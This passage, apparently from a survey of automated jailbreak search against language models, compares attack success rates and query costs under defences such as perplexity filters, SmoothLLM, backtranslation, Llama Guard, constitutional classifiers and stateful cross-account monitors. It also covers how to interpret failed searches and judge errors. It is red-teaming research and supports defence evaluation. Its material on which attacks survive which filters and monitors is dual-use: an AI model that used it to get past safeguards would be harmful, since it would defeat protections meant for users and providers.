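| Attack and target | Success rate | Published average | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
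| Comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 79.3 | 379 |
| Comparisons from a random suffix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 27.9 | 84 |
| Cross-behaviour, Llama 2 7B | 37% | 4.7 | 27 |
| Cross-behaviour, Llama 2 70B | 13% | 2.1 | 79 |

The published average number of queries for the cross-behaviour attack is lower on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than on the 7-billion-parameter version, although the larger model was much harder to break. The average includes only successful attacks, and on the larger model only the easiest requests succeeded, after few queries. This kind of average can therefore fall as a target gets safer.

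Gohil also copied the counts for PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo from an earlier paper, so the comparison mixes separate experiments with different query limits.

The choice of attacker model also affects how the methods compare. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5 7B with Mistral 7B as the attacker, Rainbow Teaming's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 77.2% to 66.4%, while PAIR's rose from 54.4% to 62.6%. The gap between them shrank from about 23 points to about 4, although neither search method had changed.

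He and colleagues avoid most of these problems by counting every reply, including refusals and blocked responses, and by counting each failed search as using its full query limit. Their table also gives success rates at several query limits, which are easier to compare than an average query count because they don't depend on how a paper treats failures.

### Isolating the search space

None of these studies changes only the search space. The study by He and colleagues comes closest, but the attacks it compares also differ in their instructions to the attacker model, the feedback they use and their rules for choosing what to try next. Any of these differences could explain why one attack outperforms another.

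In an ablation that holds more constant, Chen and colleagues compared their method with a version that chose at random which parts of the prompt to rewrite. The guided version did better on all three target models, which is evidence that guiding this choice saves queries. But both versions could write any text in the chosen places, so the test doesn't show how a search over, say, ten numbers would perform.

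A direct test would compare four versions of the search. The program would search either free text or a small set of variables, such as weights for ten styles, and it would choose each new attempt either at random or from past scores. All four versions would use the same attacker model to write the prompts, and the same target, judge, requests and query limit. Queries used for seeds and learning would count towards the limit. A judge not used in the search would score the final replies.

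Suppose the four versions had these success rates after 20 queries per request, on a model that refuses to give recipes:

| Search space | Random choice | Choice guided by past scores |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 30% | 45% |
| Ten style weights | 50% | 55% |

A paper that compared only the guided search over weights with random free text would report a gain of 25 points for its optimiser. In the full table, 20 of those points come from the smaller space and only five from the optimiser. The smaller space has an advantage of only ten points over a free-form search that uses its feedback, which is the relevant comparison for someone choosing between the two.

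The experiment would need more requests than most benchmarks contain. With 200 requests, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about five points if the samples are independent, so a true gain of five points could easily go undetected. With 800 requests, the standard error falls to 2.5 points. Using the same requests for every version would reduce it further, and repeating the experiment with a second attacker model would show whether the result depends on which model writes the prompts.

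## How do success rates change across models and defences?

Most of the query counts above come from models with no added protection. Commercial services usually put filters around the model, and these can change which attacks work and how often. A search over a small space is less able to adapt than a free-form search, because a fixed library can't supply a new kind of prompt when its old ones stop working.

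### Four defences and what each one targets

A perplexity filter rejects prompts that don't resemble ordinary language. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and at a probability of 0.0001 it is 10,000. A filter whose threshold lies between these values blocks strings of unlikely tokens, such as GCG's suffixes, but lets through fluent prompts written by a language model.

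SmoothLLM defends against attacks that tend to fail when the prompt is slightly altered. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes each one slightly at random, sends them all to the model and compares the replies. Suppose it makes ten copies of a prompt that asks for a cake recipe, and follows the majority. If each altered copy has a 30% chance of getting a recipe, the chance that at least six of the ten get one is only 5%. That chance rises to 85% if each copy has a 70% chance.

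Backtranslation is a defence against prompts that disguise what they request. A language model reads the reply and infers what request could have produced it, and the system bases its safety decision on the inferred request. If a model is meant to refuse requests for recipes, a recipe hidden in a short story might lead to the inferred request "How do I bake a cake?", which the model would refuse.

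Classifiers such as Llama Guard target recognisably harmful content. They are separate models, trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. An attack then has to pass two tests:

P(success) = P(target complies) × P(classifier accepts, given that the target complies)

If the target complies 80% of the time and the classifier accepts a quarter of those exchanges, the attack succeeds 20% of the time.

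### Thirty attacks in four orders

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* measures how defences change the best order in which to try a fixed library of 30 attacks. The researchers first recorded each attack's success rate on 50 AdvBench requests. They then tested four ways of ordering the attacks on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, with at most five attacks per request:

- The fixed ranking follows past success rates.
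- The guided ranking comes from GPT-4o, which reads the request, the past success rates, and descriptions of the attacks and the target model.
- Thompson sampling starts from the past success rates and updates them after each request.
- The guided ranking with feedback starts from GPT-4o's order and adjusts it using the results on earlier requests.

The table gives Success@1 and Success@5 in percent. The defences were tested only on GPT-5.2.

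| Target | Fixed ranking | Guided ranking | Thompson sampling | Guided with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 50 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43 / 78 | 44 / 80 |
| GPT-5.2, backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25 / 62 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2, SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26 / 55 | 28 / 55 |
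| GPT-5.2, Llama Guard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5 / 25 | 14 / 35 |

Without a defence, the order of attempts hardly affects Success@5. First-attempt success depends much more on the target model. With the same fixed-ranking rule, the first attempt succeeds on 92% of requests against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 36% against GPT-5.2.

Under Llama Guard, the fixed ranking's Success@5 falls from 77% to 19%. Its Success@3 is also 19%, so the fourth and fifth attacks added no successes. Guided ranking with feedback reaches 34.6%, which shows that the library still contained attacks that worked and that at least 15.6 of the 58 points lost by the fixed ranking were search error. Trying all 30 attacks on every request would show how much of the remaining loss was approximation error. With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of four or five points, so the gain from reordering is probably real.

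Llama Guard lowered the attacks' success rates unevenly, which changed their ranking. The attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked attack moved to first.

Backtranslation cut the fixed ranking's Success@1 from 36% to 12%, but its Success@5 only from 77% to 62%, probably because the top-ranked attack relied on disguise and some of the others didn't. Guided ranking with feedback raised Success@1 under backtranslation to 39%, above the fixed ranking's 36% with no defence.

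Reordering did little against SmoothLLM. All four methods had a Success@5 between 51% and 55%, which is within the range of chance. This suggests that SmoothLLM weakened the useful attacks without changing which ones were best, or that none of the methods could identify the new order.

### How much the feedback can change

The feedback in the fourth method is weaker than its results might suggest. For an attack that GPT-4o puts in place j out of 30, the score is

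score = (31 − j) + log[(1 + successes) / (1 + failures)]

An attack with nine failures and no successes loses 2.3 points, about the same as moving down two places. Over 100 requests, the adjustment cannot exceed 4.6 points in either direction. An attack that GPT-4o ranks near the bottom therefore stays there even if it would work every time, and it may never be tried because each request allows only five attempts. Thompson sampling can move attacks much further because it counts the past success rate as only five observations.

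That constraint also makes the guided method's results more consistent. The researchers ran both feedback methods on five different orders of the same requests. In each of the six conditions in the table, Success@5 varied by at most two points for the guided method and by two to eight points for Thompson sampling.

Guidance takes extra computation. On undefended GPT-5.2, guided ranking with feedback used 2,446 tokens per request on attacks, compared with 3,535 for the fixed ranking, but producing the guided ranking took another 11,885. About 90% of the input for producing it was cached and therefore cheaper, but guidance still used four times as many tokens in total for a gain of three points in Success@5. Under Llama Guard, guidance raises the total by about 70% and nearly doubles Success@5, so it is easier to justify there.

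### Starting without past results

A tester with a new library or a new target may have no past success rates. The researchers repeated the undefended tests without these rates, so the fixed ranking became a random order. The table again gives Success@1 and Success@5.

| Target | Random order | Guided ranking | Thompson sampling | Guided with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 / 83 | 47 / 96 | 78 / 96 | 47 / 97 |
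| Gemma 4 26B | 18 / 74 | 34 / 82 | 47 / 80 | 50 / 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 / 19 | 20 / 55 | 40 / 64 | 32 / 61 |

On GPT-5.2, trying five attacks in random order succeeded on 19% of requests, while trying the five with the best past records succeeded on 77%. Most attacks in the library fail against this model, and much of the fixed ranking's advantage comes from putting the few that work first.

Within 100 requests, Thompson sampling learned most of the information in the past results. Its Success@1 on GPT-5.2 was 40%, only three points lower than with those results. It learned this quickly partly because each request gave it up to five verdicts, whereas Shukla and colleagues' bandit rules received one per request and had 70 jailbreaks to choose from.

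GPT-4o's descriptions helped before any feedback was available, raising Success@5 on GPT-5.2 from 19% to 55%. They were less useful with feedback. Thompson sampling, which doesn't use them, had a higher Success@1 than the guided method with feedback on two of the three models. The researchers didn't repeat this test under a defence, where past results are most likely to be misleading.

### LASH under three defences

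Nafi and colleagues tested LASH, which blends prompts from other attacks, under three of the same defences. They set the perplexity threshold using the requests in JailbreakBench and applied Llama Guard to both the prompt and the reply. The table gives average success rates in percent across their six target models.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
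| LASH | 74.5 | 70.8 | 41.5 | 18.0 |
| TAP | 40.7 | 40.7 | 24.8 | 8.2 |
| FlipAttack | 38.8 | 32.2 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 34.8 | 31.0 | 24.3 | 18.5 |
| PAIR | 27.5 | 26.5 | 6.7 | 9.0 |

The perplexity filter did not change TAP's success rate and barely changed LASH's, as one would expect when a language model writes the prompts. SmoothLLM did the most damage to FlipAttack, whose fixed text transformation breaks easily when characters change.

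Llama Guard erased LASH's average lead of 40 points over AutoDAN-Turbo. LASH kept 24% of its undefended success rate, compared with 53% for AutoDAN-Turbo. On Llama 3 8B, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 39% of requests under Llama Guard and LASH on 17%. AutoDAN-Turbo is one of LASH's three sources of seed prompts, so blending its prompts with others may have made them easier for the classifier to recognise. The order was reversed on other models, such as Llama 2, where LASH reached 13% and AutoDAN-Turbo 2%.

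Nafi and colleagues say that LASH isn't defence-aware, meaning that it doesn't adapt its blends to a safeguard. If its score included the filter's output, the search might find different weights for the same seeds and improve on the 18%.

### GASP under five defences

Basani and Zhang tested GASP against five defences, but only on Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B. Without a defence, GASP's ten-attempt success rates on these models were 84% and 99% under StrongREJECT. The experiment therefore shows how well a defence protects a weak model, but little about how much it would add to a strong one.

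The lowest reported single-attempt success rates are 9% on Mistral and 12% on Falcon, both under SafeDecoding, which adjusts the model's token choices to favour refusals. The highest reported ten-attempt rates are 86% on Falcon with SmoothLLM and 80% on Mistral with Self-Reminder, an instruction that reminds the model to answer responsibly. These figures come from different defences, so they are not evidence of a rise from 12% to 86% on Falcon. Extra tries alone would also account for part of any gain from ten attempts.

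Basani and Zhang argue that readable suffixes are harder for perplexity filters to detect. In a survey of 52 people comparing prompts from four attacks, 79% found GASP's the easiest to read. But none of the five defences was a perplexity filter, so the survey supports the argument only indirectly.

GASP also succeeded against commercial models, on 47% of requests to GPT-4o and 59% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Basani and Zhang put the total cost of these results at $5.

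### Are newer models harder to break?

Small 2026 models from the leading developers resist these searches better than the open models that most studies use. LASH succeeded on 80% to 89% of requests against Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, but on 31% against GPT-5.4 nano. Eight fixed templates that succeeded on 91% of requests against older models succeeded on 11% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. But not every recent model is robust; the first-attempt success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 92%.

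How models compare can depend on the attack used. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran four free-form attacks on 100 HarmBench requests before adding their own defence. The last column of the table is for X-Teaming, an attack carried out over several turns of conversation.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | DAGR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 59% | 92% | 100% |
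| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 3% | 68% | 86% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 1% | 32% | 54% |

The stronger attacks succeed on a third to a half of requests to GPT-5 mini, and their success rates are more than 30 percentage points higher on Llama 3 8B. The two models look equally safe when tested only with PAIR and TAP.

Results from different studies are a poor basis for comparing models or defences. TAP succeeded on none of the 100 JailbreakBench requests against Llama 3 8B in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but on 68 in Nafi and colleagues' tests. This gap is larger than most of the differences between models, and the attacker models, judges and settings may all have contributed to it.

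Defence research also relies heavily on older models. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose inserting a protective vector into one of the model's middle layers. They tested it on five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Vicuna.

### Frontier models with their own filters

LASH, GASP and the scheduling study were not tested on the largest models of mid-2026 with the filters their developers deploy. The closest evidence comes from the *AI Security Leaderboard*, for which the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026. It covers requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain.

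The researchers collected 67 building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and had experts assemble another 500. The random draw searches a small set of discrete choices without feedback.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
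| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No jailbreak found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No jailbreak found |

Random search found far fewer jailbreaks than the experts did, but the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini. Random search may therefore be enough to locate a model's weakest domains. It also found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3, so newer versions were not always safer.

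FAR.AI left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, which excludes most of the searches in the earlier sections. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this omission matters. The study tested four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of obscuring the text had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from adaptive, iterative attacks.

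Results for GPT-5.6 also depend on the kind of test. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for the model family, writes that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch. Some took only hours, but the testers had extensive access that ordinary users lack. FAR.AI's result of zero on GPT-5.6 Sol therefore applies only to the attacks FAR.AI sampled.

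Much of the published evidence about deployed filters comes from human testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's filter system, which flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that consistently drew detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a low-compute probe first screens the model's internal activations in every exchange, then sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that examines both the prompt and the reply.

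Human testing doesn't show how well such filters resist automated search. UK AISI, the same government institute, has reported an automated black-box attack that succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and an OpenAI input classifier. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes how the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, though they found a way past every system's safeguards.

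Filters also block harmful requests much better on some topics than on others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. An overall success rate on a benchmark such as JailbreakBench averages over ten categories of harm, so it doesn't show differences like this.

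### Limiting queries and the information in each reply

The simplest defence that targets the search process is a limit on queries, which hurts long searches most. Best-of-N sampling succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o with 10,000 samples and on 50% with 100. A limit has little effect on searches that need few queries. LASH averaged 30 queries, and the guided ranking with feedback averaged 2.4 attacks per request on undefended GPT-5.2. These figures come from experiments with a fixed query budget, so they are only indirect evidence about rate limits on a live service.

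A provider can also make each query less useful. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose that the number of queries N needed to keep the chance of failure below ε is at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

where I is the information, in bits, that one reply gives the attacker about whether the attack will succeed. For a 5% failure rate, the top of the fraction is 4.3. A searcher who gets 0.1 bits per reply would need at least 43 queries, and one who gets 0.01 bits would need 432.

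In experiments on seven models, covering jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack, attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw token scores needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. The number of queries was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated information per reply, but only for attacks that adapted to replies.

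The measurements are more convincing than the formula, which can't be exactly right. A reply that fully answers a yes-or-no question gives one bit, so one reply is enough, but the formula would require more than four. Finding a jailbreak also differs from guessing a hidden fact because the first prompt may work. The results still support hiding token scores and reasoning, and they fit the earlier observation that searchers make little progress when they see only refusals.

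### Detecting repeated probing

A filter that checks each prompt separately gives a searcher unlimited tries. A stateful defence stores earlier prompts and looks for groups of related ones. Researchers first built such defences for image classifiers, flagging users whose new image was too close to an earlier one. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) explains that text is harder because attackers can reword a prompt freely, many innocent users send similar requests, and one attacker can use several accounts.

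In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that works across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and an embedding, then adds the request to the nearest cluster of earlier ones. When a cluster's total suspicion reaches a threshold, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together. For example, suppose the threshold is 1.2 and requests for cake recipes score 0.3 each, too low to block. Five of them in one cluster would total 1.5 and trigger a review.

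Brown and colleagues designed a monitor to catch cyberattacks split among many accounts. When benign conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to 1, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while refusing 1.47% of benign conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. That false-alarm rate is still high for a large service, because a service with a million benign conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 14,700 of them.

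The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, which it wasn't designed for. Six testers attacked successive versions for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. The monitor flagged their jailbreaks more often as related activity built up across sessions, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same attack. A search that draws on 30 templates or ten styles may reuse attacks even more, but the experiment didn't test such a search.

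*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* reports that one stateful detection defence substantially lowered the success of iterative attacks compared with judging each prompt separately, but that attackers can adapt to it.

### Replacing refusals with misleading replies

Zhao and colleagues argue that plain refusals help a search because they show which attempts failed. Their defence, ProAct, replaces a refusal with a harmless reply written to look like a successful jailbreak. A second model checks whether the reply is convincing and prompts for a better one if it isn't. If the attack's judge accepts the reply, the search stops with nothing useful to the attacker.

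On HarmBench, ProAct cut TAP's success rate against Qwen2.5 32B from 67% to 12%, and X-Teaming's against GPT-5 mini from 54% to 29%. Across four benchmarks and four attacks, it lowered success rates by an average of 61 percentage points on Qwen2.5 7B and 11 on GPT-5 mini, where the attacks succeeded less often to begin with. Against GPT-4.1 mini, X-Teaming's success rate was between 8% and 26% with a reply filter alone, and at most 2% when ProAct was added.

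Zhao and colleagues say they took success rates from the attacks' own reports, but a convincing fake should appear in those reports as a success. They must have excluded the fakes somehow, and the reductions in success rate depend on how accurately they did so.

An attacker could also check replies more carefully. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) includes the attacker's checking budget in its bounds on success, and tests a version of PAIR that scores each reply several times. If a fake reply gets past one check 90% of the time, it gets past three independent checks about 73% of the time. Checks by the same judge are likely to repeat the same mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller.

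Misleading replies could also harm honest users. ProAct gives them whenever the model refuses on safety grounds, so someone whose innocent question is wrongly refused would get a plausible but useless answer. Zhao and colleagues found no loss on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but that test isn't designed to measure wrongful refusals. Honest testers could be misled too, because a lenient judge would count the fake answers as successful jailbreaks and make the model look less safe than it is.

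## What can these searches miss, and what does a failed search show?

A search can also make a model look safer than it is by missing a prompt that works. The miss is an approximation error if the search space contains no working prompt, and a search error if it contains one that the search doesn't find.

| Cause of failure | Kind of error | Do more queries help? |
|---|---|---|
| All the working prompts lie outside the space | Approximation error | No |
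| The decoder turns many points into the same text | Search error, or approximation error if no point decodes to a working prompt | Only if they produce new text |
| Every reply so far is a refusal | Search error, if the space contains a working prompt | Yes, but no faster than random picks |
| Scores are noisy or jump between neighbours | Search error | Yes, including repeats of the same prompt |
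| The target changes during the search | Search error, or approximation error if the change blocks every working prompt in the space | Only queries to the new version |

### Telling the causes apart

If the list is short and the target runs at temperature zero, a tester can try every item. If none works, the failure is entirely due to approximation error. Nobody can try every point in a space of vectors or weights, so a failure there may come from approximation error or from the search missing a point that works.

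A decoder can also turn different vectors into the same prompt, as in InstructZero. At temperature zero, storing every prompt and skipping duplicates avoids repeated queries, but it can't make the decoder produce new prompts.

A yes-or-no score can't guide the search when every reply is a refusal. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead used the text of the target's replies and a critic model's rating from 1 to 10. They also warn that small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable changes in behaviour. A surrogate built on the assumption that neighbouring prompts score alike will then steer the search away from good prompts with low-scoring neighbours.

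A search can try a working prompt and still miss it, because the target model's replies to the same prompt vary. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 replies per request at a temperature of 0.8, a judge using the StrongREJECT criteria recorded at least one success on 50% of requests. Judge error could explain much of that rise, because a judge that wrongly counts 0.7% of useless replies as successes would also record at least one success on about 50% of requests with 100 replies each. Even so, if a prompt works 20% of the time, a search that tries it only once has an 80% chance of discarding it.

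If the provider changes the model or its filters during a search, the earlier scores apply only to the old version. The search may therefore keep avoiding prompts that would now work. Similarly, an attack ranking learned without a defence can be misleading once the defence is in place.

### What 300 failures in a row show

Suppose a tester draws 300 points independently at random from a search space, and none of the resulting prompts gets a cake recipe from a model that refuses to give them. If a share p of draws would succeed, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

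p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of draws succeed. The rule of three, a common shortcut, approximates this upper bound as 3/n after n failures.

A success rate below 1% can still matter. If the true rate is 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that 300 draws all fail, but a 99% chance that 1,000 draws include at least one success.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled, so it gives no information about text outside the space and little about text that the sampling rarely produces. If the tester draws three weights uniformly from all the combinations that add up to one, the first weight exceeds 0.98 in only one draw in 2,500 on average. A jailbreak that needs a first weight that high would probably not come up in 300 draws.

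An optimiser uses earlier results to choose each query, so its queries are not independent draws. A misleading early score may lead it to send 300 variations on one idea. The formula can still apply to whole searches if each starts afresh and shares no memory with the others. If 20 such searches all fail on the same request, the search procedure's success rate on that request is below about 14%, with 95% confidence.

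Searches that stop early should not simply be counted as failures. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, treats a failed search as one that had not succeeded by its limit, as medical trials treat patients who leave early. Suppose four of ten searches succeed within 20 queries, and the provider then closes the accounts running three of the others. The last three continue to 100 queries, and one succeeds. Counting five successes in ten gives a success rate of 50%. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard tool for such data, takes the proportion that did not succeed among the searches that completed each stage. It multiplies these proportions, 6/10 × 2/3 = 0.4, and estimates that 60% of searches would succeed within 100 queries. This assumes that the closures were unrelated to how close a search was to succeeding.

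### How much should a failed search change a tester's mind?

A bound on a rate doesn't tell a tester how strongly to favour "this model is safe" over "this model is vulnerable". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio. If each independent trial would succeed with probability q₁ against the vulnerable model and q₀ against the safe one, then n failures multiply the odds that the model is vulnerable by

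[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the vulnerable model fails on 1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.5%, passing all 520 cuts the odds that a model is the vulnerable one about fourteenfold. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.3. A benchmark of this size therefore gives almost no evidence about rare failures, though it can give good evidence about common ones.

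A strong search can provide much more evidence when it fails. If it succeeds 90% of the time against a vulnerable model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is vulnerable by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence at the rarer pair of rates. But if the search succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence, so a high attack success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test.

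Before relying on a failed search, a tester should run the same search, with the same query limit, on models with known weaknesses. If it fails there too, its failure on the new model means little. This check can't cover every case. Kaur notes that if a model recognises a test and becomes cautious, all its replies depend on that one decision, so more prompts add little evidence.

### Why high coverage does not limit the worst case

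Shihab and Afrin proved that a grid search that finds no failure in 96% of its cells can still leave room for a serious one. They targeted process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, rather than chat models. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct solution into a wrong one and raised its score.

They first simulated a grid of 576 cells with known severities, scaled so that the worst was 1. After MAP-Elites explored the grid, the program reduced the severity of every visited cell to almost zero.

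| Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% left the worst case unchanged because the most severe remaining cell was still unvisited. If each repaired cell has a proven limit on severity, coverage constrains the average severity and the share of cells above that limit, but not the worst case, since a single missed cell may be the most severe.

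A limit on the worst case needs geometric information that a count of cells lacks:

worst severity ≤ ε + L · r

Here ε is the highest severity among the attacks the tester has checked, r (the covering radius) is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest checked one, and L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. If ε = 0.02, L = 0.5 and r = 0.4, no attack can have a severity above 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.22.

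All three parts are hard to obtain for language. The distance has to compare complete attacks, including the problem they apply to, because two attacks in the same cell can differ greatly. The tester also has to establish L and r for attacks nobody has tried. Shihab and Afrin put measured values into the formula for a real reward model but call the result a diagnostic, not a guarantee. The difficulty is probably greater for chat models. In one of the prompt searches described earlier, removing a single apostrophe changed the reply, so L could be very large for any ordinary measure of distance between texts.

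The real reward models also had a weakness that depended on how the program combined the step scores. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found 44 successful attacks when the program averaged the scores and one when it used the lowest score. Most of the attacks worked by adding empty steps. If four steps average 0.6, adding four empty steps that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.75 but can't raise the minimum.

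MAP-Elites itself added little. With 45 evaluations per problem, it found successful attacks in 40% of the grid's 25 cells, compared with 48% for both random edits and a sweep through every cell. Fine-tuning the reward model on attacks found at random also repaired it at least as well as fine-tuning on attacks from MAP-Elites.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

Nasr and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that failed attacks can give false reassurance. They attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using methods tuned to each one. Earlier tests of these defences had mostly used fixed sets of known attacks or optimisers that weren't adapted to the defence.

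The new attacks all proposed prompts, scored them, selected the best and updated the search in a loop. One version used gradients, another used reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model rewrite earlier attempts. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Result of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
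| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% success on all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% success |
| Separate filter models | 4 | Over 90% success on three, 71% on the other |
| Checks that rely on hidden information | 2 | 95% success on one; the other failed in every case |

Only 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against one of the trained defences, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The search succeeded 95% of the time against the hidden-information defence in the table, and had reached 76% before it used any information about how the defence worked.

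Only two of the 12 results concern jailbreaks; the other ten concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. Both jailbreak results used the probabilities that the target assigned to chosen words, which a searcher with text-only access cannot see. Nasr and colleagues also assumed ample computing power, so their success rates show that the defences can fail but not how many queries an ordinary attacker would need.

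On a selected subset of the prompt-injection tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person outperforms the search. Individual submissions rarely worked. Against one defence, their success rate ranged from 0% to 2.4% across six models. At one model's rate of 0.4%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 30% of the time.

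Their automated search used a MAP-Elites grid based on prompt length and diversity to choose which attempts to build on, while a language model wrote the text freely. The grid worked better than a simpler evolutionary method in a few settings, but the researchers doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

### Finding the judge's mistakes

A search that maximises a judge's score will find the judge's mistakes along with the target's. Suppose only five of 1,000 prompts would get a cake recipe. A judge that recognises four of those five and wrongly passes 2% of the other replies will flag about 24 prompts, 20 of them by mistake. The optimiser can't distinguish the real successes from the mistakes, so it will make variations of whichever it finds first.

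Nasr and colleagues saw this with reinforcement learning. In one test, the attacker raised its score by repeating text, which language models tend to copy, without learning anything about the defence. They therefore checked all their reported successes by hand.

*ATTCK-R* (2026), which uses a judge to plan attacks over several turns, compares that judge with human labels on 279 replies. The judge passed 9.6% of the harmless replies (α) and missed 14.8% of the harmful ones (β). If each request gets one judged reply, the measured success rate is

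measured ASR = (1 − β) · true ASR + α · (1 − true ASR)

With these error rates, a target that never gives a harmful reply would appear to give one on 9.6% of requests, and a target that gives one on 80% of requests would appear to do so on 70%. The correction doesn't apply to a search that keeps the best-scoring reply from many attempts, because selection raises the share of false positives.

Missed successes matter more for a failed search. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 human-labelled replies. The last column below divides the 1% bound from 300 failed draws by the share of harmful replies that each judge flagged, which gives a bound on the true success rate.

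| Judge | Flagged replies that were harmful | Harmful replies that it flagged | Bound after 300 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 1.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 6% | 17% |

If the weakest judge records 300 failures, the true jailbreak rate could still be one in six. The three general-purpose models in the table are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger judges may do much better.

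*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests judges on the replies that a search is most likely to return. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, kept only the replies that an initial judge had flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. By their counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and non-harmful replies. On a balanced subset, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Accuracy over all replies would be higher, because this test deliberately used hard cases, with the obvious refusals removed by the initial judge.

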